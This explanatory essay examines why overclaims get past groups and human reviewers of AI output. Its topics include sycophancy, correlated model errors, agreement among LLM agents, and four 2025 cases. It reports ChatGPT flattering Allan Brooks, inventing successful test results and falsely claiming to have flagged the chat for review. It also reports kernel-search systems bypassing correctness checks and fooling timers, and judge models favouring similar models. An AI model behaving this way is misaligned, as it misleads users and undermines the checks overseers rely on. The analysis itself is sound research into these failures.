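| Mindguards | No one has the role, though a summary that drops a caveat has a similar effect |

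The motive for groupthink does not carry over to conversations with a chatbot. Schlesinger risked losing his colleagues, his job and the president's good opinion if he dissented. A user who disagrees with a chatbot risks none of these and can end the conversation. Some people become attached to a chatbot, but this is not loyalty to a group that could exclude them. Training already explains why the model tends to agree, so there is no need to suppose that it fears exclusion.

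For one person and one model, sycophancy is the simpler explanation because it accounts for the missing dissent and apparent unanimity without cohesion, loyalty or an outside threat. It also correctly predicts who defers to whom. In Janis's groups, the doubter defers to the leader and ends up supporting something they had doubts about, whereas in a sycophantic chat the model defers to the user, who may feel no pressure and may never have had any doubts. As shown in the sampling account, the user's confidence can then grow even if they weigh what they are told correctly.

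If groupthink is the cause, overclaims should also become more common as people grow more attached to the chatbot or feel more threatened. If sycophancy is the cause, overclaims should become less common when users ask questions without revealing their opinions, however attached they are. No experiment described so far compares these predictions directly. In Cheng and colleagues' quarrel experiments, the supposed source of the advice, human or AI, made little difference to people's judgements. This counts slightly against an explanation based on belonging, though advice from an unknown person doesn't involve much belonging either.

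Groupthink may still matter when several people share a model. Committee members can fear exclusion, and if the chair puts a favoured plan to an agreeable model and reads out the reply, the plan seems to gain an independent supporter. A junior member who objects must then contradict both the chair and the model. This is a conjecture, but it requires only a sycophantic model and a directive leader, and directive leadership is one of the better-supported parts of Janis's theory.

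### Hutchins's talking networks

Groups can also become overconfident because of how their members are connected, whatever the members want. Hutchins showed this with a computer simulation, published first in the 1991 chapter *The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition* and again in chapter 5 of *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

Each simulated person is a small network of units, and each unit represents one hypothesis about the situation. For example, a sailor who sees another ship's lights at night might consider whether it is approaching or heading the same way. Compatible hypotheses strengthen one another, and conflicting ones weaken one another. The network starts with some initial leanings, receives outside evidence and settles into one of the coherent interpretations. By then the active units are suppressing their rivals, so late contrary evidence has little effect. The network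 therefore shows confirmation bias even though the model includes no desire to be right.

Hutchins then joined several networks into a community by linking units in one to units in another, so that one network's confidence in a hypothesis raised its neighbours' confidence in it. The strength of these links represents how persuasive the members are. Without links, networks that differ in their starting leanings, evidence or internal connections tend to reach different interpretations. Each time Hutchins restarted the community with greater persuasiveness, the networks moved faster, in groups, to the available interpretations, and once there they responded "only a little" to further evidence.

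The extreme case is a "megamind" of the kind Isaac Asimov imagined, in which every mind has full access to every other. Hutchins concludes that it would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual mind. In a tightly linked network, new evidence has to compete with everyone else's settled units as well as its own, and they all settled at the same time for the same reasons.

Hutchins answers "Perhaps" to the question of whether communication in a real community could ever be rich enough for this. Among other evidence, he cites Robert Buckhout, who reported in 1982 that when witnesses to a crime composed a joint description of the suspect, it was more complete than their individual reports but contained significantly more false details, many of them stereotyped. An account that is fuller and more confident but contains more errors is close to an overclaim.

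Giving one network authority over the others changed the result, and the effect depended on which networks could communicate. If the authority receives nothing from the others, one of them may well find the right interpretation, but the search "might as well have never happened". Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which someone on board had read the situation correctly but the reading never reached the person in command. In another version, the authority receives reports from all the other networks, which do not communicate with one another. Its interpretation then follows the overall weight of their reports and can change as that weight shifts. This suggests that someone who consults several AI models or colleagues should collect all their answers before sharing any among them.

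The simulation is very abstract, and its networks cannot check facts or find out where a belief came from. Words also carry much less information than a direct link between minds would. But a chatbot bases each reply on the earlier conversation, so whatever it and the user have already agreed on can influence the next answer. *Talking Nets*, by Van Overwalle and Heylighen, later extended the model by letting the links change with experience. A link, which represents trust, strengthens when the information it carries fits the receiving network's existing beliefs. This is a sensible way to filter out unreliable sources, but it would also lead a person to trust a sycophantic chatbot more with every agreeable reply.

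### Does less communication help?

If rich communication can make a group stubborn, perhaps its members should talk less. The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion in 2007 with a different model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains and tests his model. In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they think the new drug's rate could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug they currently think is better, sees the results of their neighbours in the network, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

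In a complete network, where every doctor sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck with the new drug can mislead all the doctors at once. They go back to the old drug and nobody collects any more data on the new one, so they never correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring and each sees results from only two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep trying the new drug long enough to learn that it is better. Sparse networks in Zollman's simulations therefore took longer to reach a conclusion but were right more often.

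Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage usually vanished. With ten doctors, it was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and zero when the drug worked 52.5% of the time or more. It also shrank with more patients per round or more doctors. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the complete network found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. However, the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

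So restricting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with nearly equal options and scarce data. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better solutions than hiding good data. A group can keep some members working on the less popular option, or require more evidence before anyone settles on an option. They also point to a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some agents are biased and simply try to sway the rest. Well-connected networks did better in that model.

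This doesn't refute Hutchins, because the two models involve sharing different things. Zollman's doctors share results, and more results are nearly always useful, whereas Hutchins's networks share convictions, and a conviction that has circulated through the group can look like new support for itself. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes a simulation by Robin Glinton and colleagues in which agents also share convictions. A few agents had noisy sensors, and every agent told its neighbours when it changed its mind, but not why. When agents gave their neighbours too little credence, nothing spread, and when they gave too much, a single announcement was often enough to convert the next agent. Between these extremes, most changes of mind stayed local, but occasionally one more sensor reading set off a cascade through the entire network. In the paper's illustrated example,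 the first nine readings persuade one agent, and the tenth starts a cascade that persuades all the others.

In a follow-up with a mixed population, the "humans" were agents that others believed more readily but that updated their own beliefs less often. Adding a few of them helped beliefs spread, but adding more slowed the spread. The researchers assumed these traits rather than measuring them, so the result is weak evidence about real teams.

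Other work also gives no simple rule. In *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016), groups whose members never shared information did worst, even when the members were biased. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on people and language models, cites one result in which moderately sparse connections between models worked best and another in which irregular connections worked best. In a 2008 experiment by Winter Mason and colleagues, less connected groups of people seemed to do better on the harder searches, which is closer to what Rosenstock and colleagues would predict.

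Unlike Zollman's doctors, a person alone with a chatbot is in a network of two and needs other sources more than isolation. Talking less to the chatbot would help mainly if the person used the time to look at something the conversation hadn't already shaped.

### When all the members are models

Studying groups of language models can help test how much of the pattern depends on human motives. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used records of 100 real groups discussing a logic puzzle online and had models repeat the discussions.

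The puzzle is Peter Wason's card selection task, which is different from his 2-4-6 problem. Four cards show, say, a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and participants must choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, but many people choose the vowel and the even number. Current models usually get it right, which would have spoiled the comparison. Shao therefore created one agent for each original participant and gave it that person's pre-discussion answer as its starting belief. The agents then talked in rounds and could pass. All ran on DeepSeek's V4 Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before replying. With three sets of instructions and three repetitions, this came to 1,800 discussions.

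About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and depending on how one counts these silent members, between 24% and 57% of the human groups ended in full agreement. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everybody posted. In that comparison, 51.1% of the human groups reached full consensus, against 85.2% of the chat-mode groups and 95.6% of the reasoning-mode groups. Counting only the answers that people submitted gives almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points.

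High agreement did not reliably indicate that the answer was right. Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning-mode groups still agreed in 98.7% of cases, but they agreed on a wrong answer in 74.0% of cases, compared with 12.0% on the familiar version.

Shao also ran the familiar puzzle with the agents unable to see each other's messages. The chat-mode results separate the effect of discussion from the answers the agents would have given without it.

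| Chat mode, familiar puzzle | Messages hidden | Messages visible |
|---|---|---|
| All agree on the right answer | 26.3% | 55.0% |
| All agree on a wrong answer | 4.7% | 32.0% |
| No full agreement | 69.0% | 13.0% |

Discussion increased correct agreement by about 29 points and wrong agreement by about 27, so it greatly reduced disagreement but favored correct answers only slightly. In the reasoning mode, by contrast, 91% of groups already agreed without seeing any messages, all of them on the correct answer. When messages were visible, every group agreed, but 11.7% agreed on a wrong answer.

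These agents had no careers or friendships at stake, yet they reached unanimity far more often than the people they stood in for. The motives Janis described are therefore not necessary for excessive agreement, at least among models. Telling the chat-mode agents to stay in role reduced the rate of full consensus from 98.7% to 81.7%, but reminding them of their starting belief at every turn did not reduce it further.

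The study covers only one puzzle and one model, apart from a check with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which also agreed too often. Shao added the two fairer comparisons after seeing the data, although the comparison planned in advance shows a larger gap in the same direction. In a small trial on the ethics of AI in hiring, with only five groups and 20 people, the agents agreed less than the humans did, so the excess agreement may be specific to questions with a right answer. Because the models replaced the people, the study doesn't measure how readily a person and a model agree with each other. It is more directly a warning to anyone who asks several agents to debate a claim and treats their unanimity as confirmation.

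### Agreement without any discussion

Shao's reasoning-mode agents mostly agreed before they communicated. They were right on the familiar puzzle, but models can also make the same mistakes independently because they learned from overlapping data by similar methods. When several judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

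Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), and also found that models acting as judges tend to favour models that resemble them. Both studies predate the current generation of models, but neither gives any reason to think the problem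 has gone away.

A standard formula shows what correlation costs. Suppose that n reviewers each score a claim, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the variance of one reviewer's error is σ², the variance of the error in their average score is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent reviewers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

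m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation hardly helps. A hundred are equivalent to about 1.66, and the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

(The 0.6 in this example is not the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured. Their figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong, whereas ρ here describes how the errors in two reviewers' scores vary together.)

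The effect on a simple approval can be much larger. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20% of overclaims. If they err independently, all five miss a given overclaim with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose they all give the same verdict on 60% of claims, as if one reviewer had decided for everyone, and judge the other 40% independently. The correlation between any two reviewers is again 0.6, but all five now miss an overclaim about 12% of the time, so their five approvals are much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

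The formula also leaves out shared bias, because it treats errors as varying around the truth. If every reviewer leans towards the stronger wording on every claim, averaging will not remove the lean, however many reviewers there are and whatever their correlation. Hahn uses a related identity, in which the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. If the true figure is 50 and two people say 40 and 70, their average of 55 has a squared error of 25, which is 250 minus 225. If they talk and both settle on 55, the average is no worse than before, but nobody can tell from their answers that there was ever any doubt.

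A team that can choose its reviewers gains more from adding one who makes different errors than from adding another similar one. A sixth reviewer whose errors also correlate at 0.6 with the others' raises the group's worth from about 1.47 independent reviewers to 1.5. A sixth who is no more accurate than the rest but makes unrelated errors raises it to about 2.47, provided that the final score gives that person's view enough weight and that they form it before seeing the other five reviews.

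## How have overclaims got past everyone in real cases?

In most experiments, only one person has a chance to notice an overclaim. In ordinary life, friends, colleagues, employers and readers may notice it too. Four cases from 2025 are documented well enough to show what people knew and which checks they thought someone else had made.

### Allan Brooks's discovery

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could, among other things, break the encryption protecting payments worldwide. The New York Times analysed his chat history, and its report appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over copyright.) Over 21 days, Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

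The conversation began with a question about pi. Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", then called his vague idea about numbers that change over time "revolutionary". That same night Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered "not even remotely crazy" and mentioned that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal degree either. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times over the three weeks, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

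All fifty checks went to one model working from the same story. Under the formula for correlated reviewers, fifty reviews with identical errors count as only one, and even that one is weak evidence if the reviewer tends to say yes. Starting a new chat might not have helped, because ChatGPT had recently gained a memory feature that carried over details from earlier conversations.

Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote programs for him to run, but he had no training in computer science and, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), no idea what the code was doing. When the real attempts to crack codes made little progress, ChatGPT began to report successes that had not happened, and Brooks took these reports for real test results. The reporters showed some of the material to the mathematician Terence Tao, who noticed that it blurred technical terms with their everyday meanings. Tao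 added that language models often "just cheat" when asked for code to verify something.

Other people had a chance to stop Brooks. He sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic but no better able than he was to judge the mathematics. His older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which replied with a long message that included a section on why he was not having delusions of grandeur.

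Brooks also wrote to security agencies and cryptographers. Almost nobody answered, though one mathematician at a US federal agency asked for proof. Experts who ignore a message have probably judged it not worth their time, but silence is easy to reinterpret. ChatGPT told Brooks that people weren't replying because his findings were so serious. This resembles the symptom that Janis called explaining away warnings, except that here one party, ChatGPT, did most of the explaining.

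Brooks consulted a second model, Google's Gemini, at least twice. The first time, Milton reports, Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, Brooks would be a modern-day Einstein. Brooks took some comfort from this, although it gave no reason to think the theory was true. On 24 May, after astronomers had not answered another round of messages, he realised that his earlier questions had been leading. He then presented the claims to Gemini as a hypothetical case and asked for the odds that they were wrong. Gemini put the chance that they were right at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks copied replies between Gemini and ChatGPT for half an hour, until ChatGPT admitted that none of it was real.

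The reporters gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked for the next reply. Wherever the models joined the conversation, they responded much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini was not simply the more sensible model. The newspaper's explanation is that Gemini could recognise the fantasy because it received the whole story in one message, without the long build-up. Milton's account suggests that a fresh start was not enough, since Brooks also had to ask a neutral question. Michigan Public (2026) reports that his certainty had already started to weaken when nobody replied to him, so the experts' silence also helped.

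OpenAI was better placed than anyone to see what was happening. Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025) reports the findings of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full chats. After Brooks saw through the illusion, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. When Brooks wrote to the company himself, support staff at first sent largely generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

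Adler also ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that label messages by type, on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They marked 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about how special Brooks was. Adler concluded that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". If so, the company could have got the information and had the authority to act on it, but had not made anyone responsible for doing so.

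Clinicians disagree about how much of the belief came from Brooks himself. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's therapist, who had met him, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

By September 2025, similar cases were common enough that eggsyntax, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, published a general warning titled *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. It lists typical signs, many of which fit Brooks. The signs include a long conversation or a chatbot with its memory switched on, a person who has published no research in the field, a theory that mixes several subjects and new terminology, and experts who do not reply. The chatbot may also have assured the person that they aren't crazy.

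eggsyntax advises such people to give the work to a model that has never seen it, without saying whose it is, and to decide beforehand how much weight the answer will get. People should not take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably talk them out of it. Brooks did take it back, and ChatGPT did at first defend the theory, but he kept returning to Gemini as well.

The warning gives no count of cases, and one reader asked in the comments whether such people actually exist. They do exist. LessWrong has a category for rejected posts that look like the product of a "sycophancy trap", and by January 2026 Brooks was overseeing a support group of more than 200 people, though some had joined because of a relative. Neither fact shows how common such beliefs are among chatbot users.

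### An outline passed between two law firms

Brooks couldn't judge the mathematics and got no useful answer from those who could. But in Lacey v. State Farm, every participant was a lawyer, and any of them could have found the errors by looking up the cited cases.

Jackie Lacey was suing her insurer, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents the insurer could withhold as legally privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to deal with such disputes. Wilner asked both sides for short briefs. His order on what followed, *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), includes the lawyers' sworn statements, so readers can follow the brief almost day by day.

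Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial. On 9 April 2025 he emailed an outline of the argument to two lawyers at K&L Gates, which also represented Lacey. He had done part of the research with three AI tools, CoCounsel, Google Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool, and did not say so.

Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the draft. He verified the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline, which he believed were "true, accurate, and already cite checked". He had worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, made general comments on the draft without going through the citations. On 13 April Copeland said his firm would finalise and file the brief, and Keech "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include a citation check. Copeland assumed that the people responsible for the drafting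 had checked the cases.

So each of the three thought the check belonged to a stage of the work someone else was handling. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

The false material made Lacey's position look stronger than the real sources did. The brief attributed a false quotation to a real 1985 decision, saying that an insurer's claims-file materials are not privileged unless they are written by or for lawyers to obtain legal advice. The lawyers later replaced it with a general remark from the same decision that privilege should be construed strictly. The brief also cited an invented case to support its statement that California courts are especially sceptical of broad privilege claims in cases like this one. The lawyers replaced that case with a ruling from Arizona. Wilner accepted that the false citations "weren't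 too far off the mark" on the law, but called this a weak defence.

The brief nearly convinced Wilner, who found its authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to read them. He could not find two of them as cited and emailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later they sent a revised brief that fixed those two citations but left about half a dozen other AI errors in place. Vahedy had confirmed the replacements. Keech thought the errors were probably limited to the two citations and caused by problems with uploading the document.

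After being warned about two errors, the lawyers had fixed only those two. They did not check the whole brief until Wilner ordered Copeland or Keech to review every citation personally and attest to the result. That order made someone responsible for the check for the first time, and the lawyers found the remaining mistakes within three days.

K&L Gates had a policy that blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without specific training, but it could not help when AI-generated material arrived by email from a trusted colleague at another firm. Copeland knew where the material came from and was familiar with the California State Bar's guidance on the risks of AI. Even he could not say whether a tool had invented the false passages or he had made mistakes in copying out his research, so nobody could fully trace the errors to their source.

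Wilner called the affair "a collective debacle". He disregarded the brief, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them and penalised no individual lawyer. Under federal court rules, a lawyer who presents a brief certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, so the error was not quite unowned. The lawyers also had the means and authority to make that inquiry.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

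The lawyers' AI research was faulty from the start. In October 2025, by contrast, GPT-5 did useful work, which people at OpenAI then misdescribed.

In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began a website cataloguing problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The site now has 1,217 problems, of which 652 remain unsolved, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The Decoder reports that in 2025 the site's label "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

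eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* sets out the posts in order. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted about ten problems "listed as open" that GPT-5 had identified, and eleven more on which it had got part of the way. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, and added that all of them had "been open for decades". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had not known about them.

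The overclaim came from changing "listed as open", which describes a website's listing, to "previously unsolved", which describes the state of mathematics. This is a clear case of what Li calls claim drift, and it happened between two posts written by people. It also depended on the model searching well, because a weaker search would have missed the papers and left nothing to announce.

The missing check was as simple as asking Bloom what "open" meant or looking at the dates on the papers. It is unclear whether Weil misunderstood Sellke's post or just worded his own carelessly. Readers had good reason to assume that a vice president for science had confirmed such a claim with the people who did the work. The correction came from Bloom, the one person who knew exactly what the label meant, and he could make it only because the claim was public. The researchers admitted the mistake, and most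 of the posts disappeared.

Some of the criticism went too far in the other direction. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that GPT-5 had regurgitated answers from the internet "as its own". That does not fit Bloom's account, in which the model found references to other people's work. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) described the work more carefully. The paper, whose co-authors include Sellke and Weil, covers the first part of its work on Erdős problems in a chapter called "Deep literature search".

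The episode is weak evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, since AI has solved many open problems since then. The best-known example from Erdős's list, described in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved his 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published the result with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on whether the proof was correct and why it mattered, a review that the October announcement lacked.

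Even so, the same mistake happened again. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a student working with his friend Liam Price, posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Erdős Problem 333. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no human had solved it. Within hours another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. Ten days later the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

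Price's case can be compared with Brooks's. Price never finished his studies, uses a chatbot and says he cannot verify the solutions it gives him. He asks a fresh copy of the chatbot to check each answer and repeats this until the solution looks workable. These checks would not be enough on their own, but Barreto then helps him find mathematicians willing to read the result. In May 2026, he and Barreto published a solution to another Erdős problem with Tao and others.

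Many other people skip that last step. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that there are now papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI wrote the proof, checked it and drafted the text, and that "no human is going to read it".

Counts of AI successes can hide the same confusion. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site had labelled open. The team had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating this as 13 successes in 700 attempts, because the 13 include both new proofs and solutions found in old papers, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The community's record of AI work on the problems now lists literature searches separately, with 77 problems in that category by the end of June 2026.

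### Speed-ups that skipped the work

In the other three cases, somebody could have caught the error by asking a person or opening a document. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, automatically checked every result, but the check was faulty.

In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Outsiders who tried the published code soon found problems, including a kernel that ran slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check in the evaluation code.

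This can happen without anyone intending it, because of how such systems search. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in a later Sakana system. Language models propose several kernels. An evaluation program runs the promising ones, compares their output with that of the original code and times them. The models then see some of the kernels that passed, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose new ones. A kernel that skips part of the calculation but still passes the comparison will look extremely fast, so the loop keeps it and shows it to the models as an example. A more thorough search is more likely to find any flaw in the test.

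Lange and colleagues ran the later system on KernelBench, a standard set of such tasks, and found an average speed-up of 3.13 times. After they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. One reason is that KernelBench tests each task with inputs of a single size and type, so a kernel can pass without working on other inputs. Including the flawed tasks more than doubled the average here, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the February result was false.

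A few fake results are enough to distort an average. Suppose that 97 of 100 kernels run 1.5 times as fast as the originals, and the other three have fake speed-ups of 55 times. The average is then

(97 × 1.5 + 3 × 55) / 100 ≈ 3.1

which is about twice the real improvement, although 97% of the measurements are correct.

Other groups have had similar trouble. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that its system could fool the benchmark's timer by starting extra streams of work on the chip, which made it appear 18 times faster with no real speed-up. The paper adds that detecting such tricks often takes careful human inspection. *CUDA Agent* (2026) mentions the problem in Sakana's earlier work and lists precautions against it. These include locking the evaluation files so that the model cannot change them, testing each kernel on five random inputs, and forbidding kernels to call the standard library's ready-made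 versions.

This case comes closest of the four to an unowned error. The evaluation program was supposed to check the results, but it could only compare numbers and measure time. Sakana's researchers had the authority to question a result, but they saw a score that looked like success. Readers of the announcement presumably assumed that someone at the company had looked closely at the most surprising kernels. Still, the researchers could have inspected those kernels, and a hundredfold gain over widely used code was a good reason to do so. Outsiders could find the flaw because Sakana had published its code.

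The table shows where the missing check lay in each case.

| Case | Where the check was missing | What people relied on | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | In the conversation | ChatGPT's reassurance and its reports of successful tests | Experts' silence, then a neutral question to another model |
| Lacey v. State Farm | At the handover between firms | The belief that a colleague had checked the citations | The special master looked up the cases |
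| Erdős problems | In the announcement | The label "open" on a website | The website's owner objected in public |
| AI CUDA Engineer | In the measurement | The score from an automatic test | Outsiders ran the published code |

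## Why does human review miss the AI's errors?

Organisations that worry about an AI's mistakes usually have a person check its output, and some laws require this. The check often catches fewer errors than they expect. A reviewer may accept an answer without examining it, lack the knowledge to judge it, feel surer than they should, or make less effort because someone else is checking too. These causes often occur together, but the differences matter because a reviewer's responsibility for an error depends partly on whether they could have caught it.

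### People and AI against the better of the two

The usual baseline for this question is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

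The meta-analysis compares tasks with different scoring by using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64, a medium to large gain), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
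| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. The standard is also demanding, because outside an experiment people may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better.

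In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, slightly worse than the AI alone. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

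Some simple arithmetic shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose that an AI answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share a of them right. A reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers, but also spoils a share s of its right ones. The final accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × c − a × s

so the review helps only if (1 − a) × c is larger than a × s. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, the review still helps as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than 21% of the right answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 2.6%. The same person could therefore be a useful check on a weak model and make a strong one worse.

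The results of these experiments vary enormously, and nearly all of them predate the everyday use of chatbots. AI has become stronger since then. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis and treatment recommendations among the tasks in which language models reportedly outperform doctors. Where that is true, a doctor who reviews the AI's answers is in the situation described in the table's last row, where the combination did worse than the AI alone.

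Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, propose a framework for explaining when a team should do better, but they report no new experiment. In their framework, AI systems check for errors consistently but can fail with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, while people can reflect on a judgement but miss routine errors when tired. They recommend that the AI flag anomalies and people decide what to do about them, with explicit rules for when to defer and when to override. This is plausible, but it depends on people questioning the AI's output.

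### Accepting what one could have checked

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional sources or both. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

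Doctors who got sound recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who got the flawed set. Assessors who didn't know which advice each doctor had received also gave a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, which averaged 84.9% and 73.3% for the two groups. If the whole gap in first choices came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower but still above 60%. So the doctors still got many of these cases right, but the training did not fully protect them from the bad advice.

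The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of the doctors' errors came from automation bias. Wrong advice may have misled some doctors, while others may have failed a case because they needed good advice to get it right.

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles rather than assessing patients. The questions were in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an AI when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, so some people got questions wrong that they would have got right on their own.

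People miss the AI's errors partly because they don't put enough effort into checking its answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that in the third experiment, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on each answer raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Evidently, many of them had already been able to catch the errors. But people may also have learned from the feedback that the assistant was unreliable, and even with the bonus and feedback they accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

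### Having nothing to check against

Trying harder doesn't help a reviewer who has no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Allan Brooks asked for more than 50 reality checks and still couldn't judge the mathematics.

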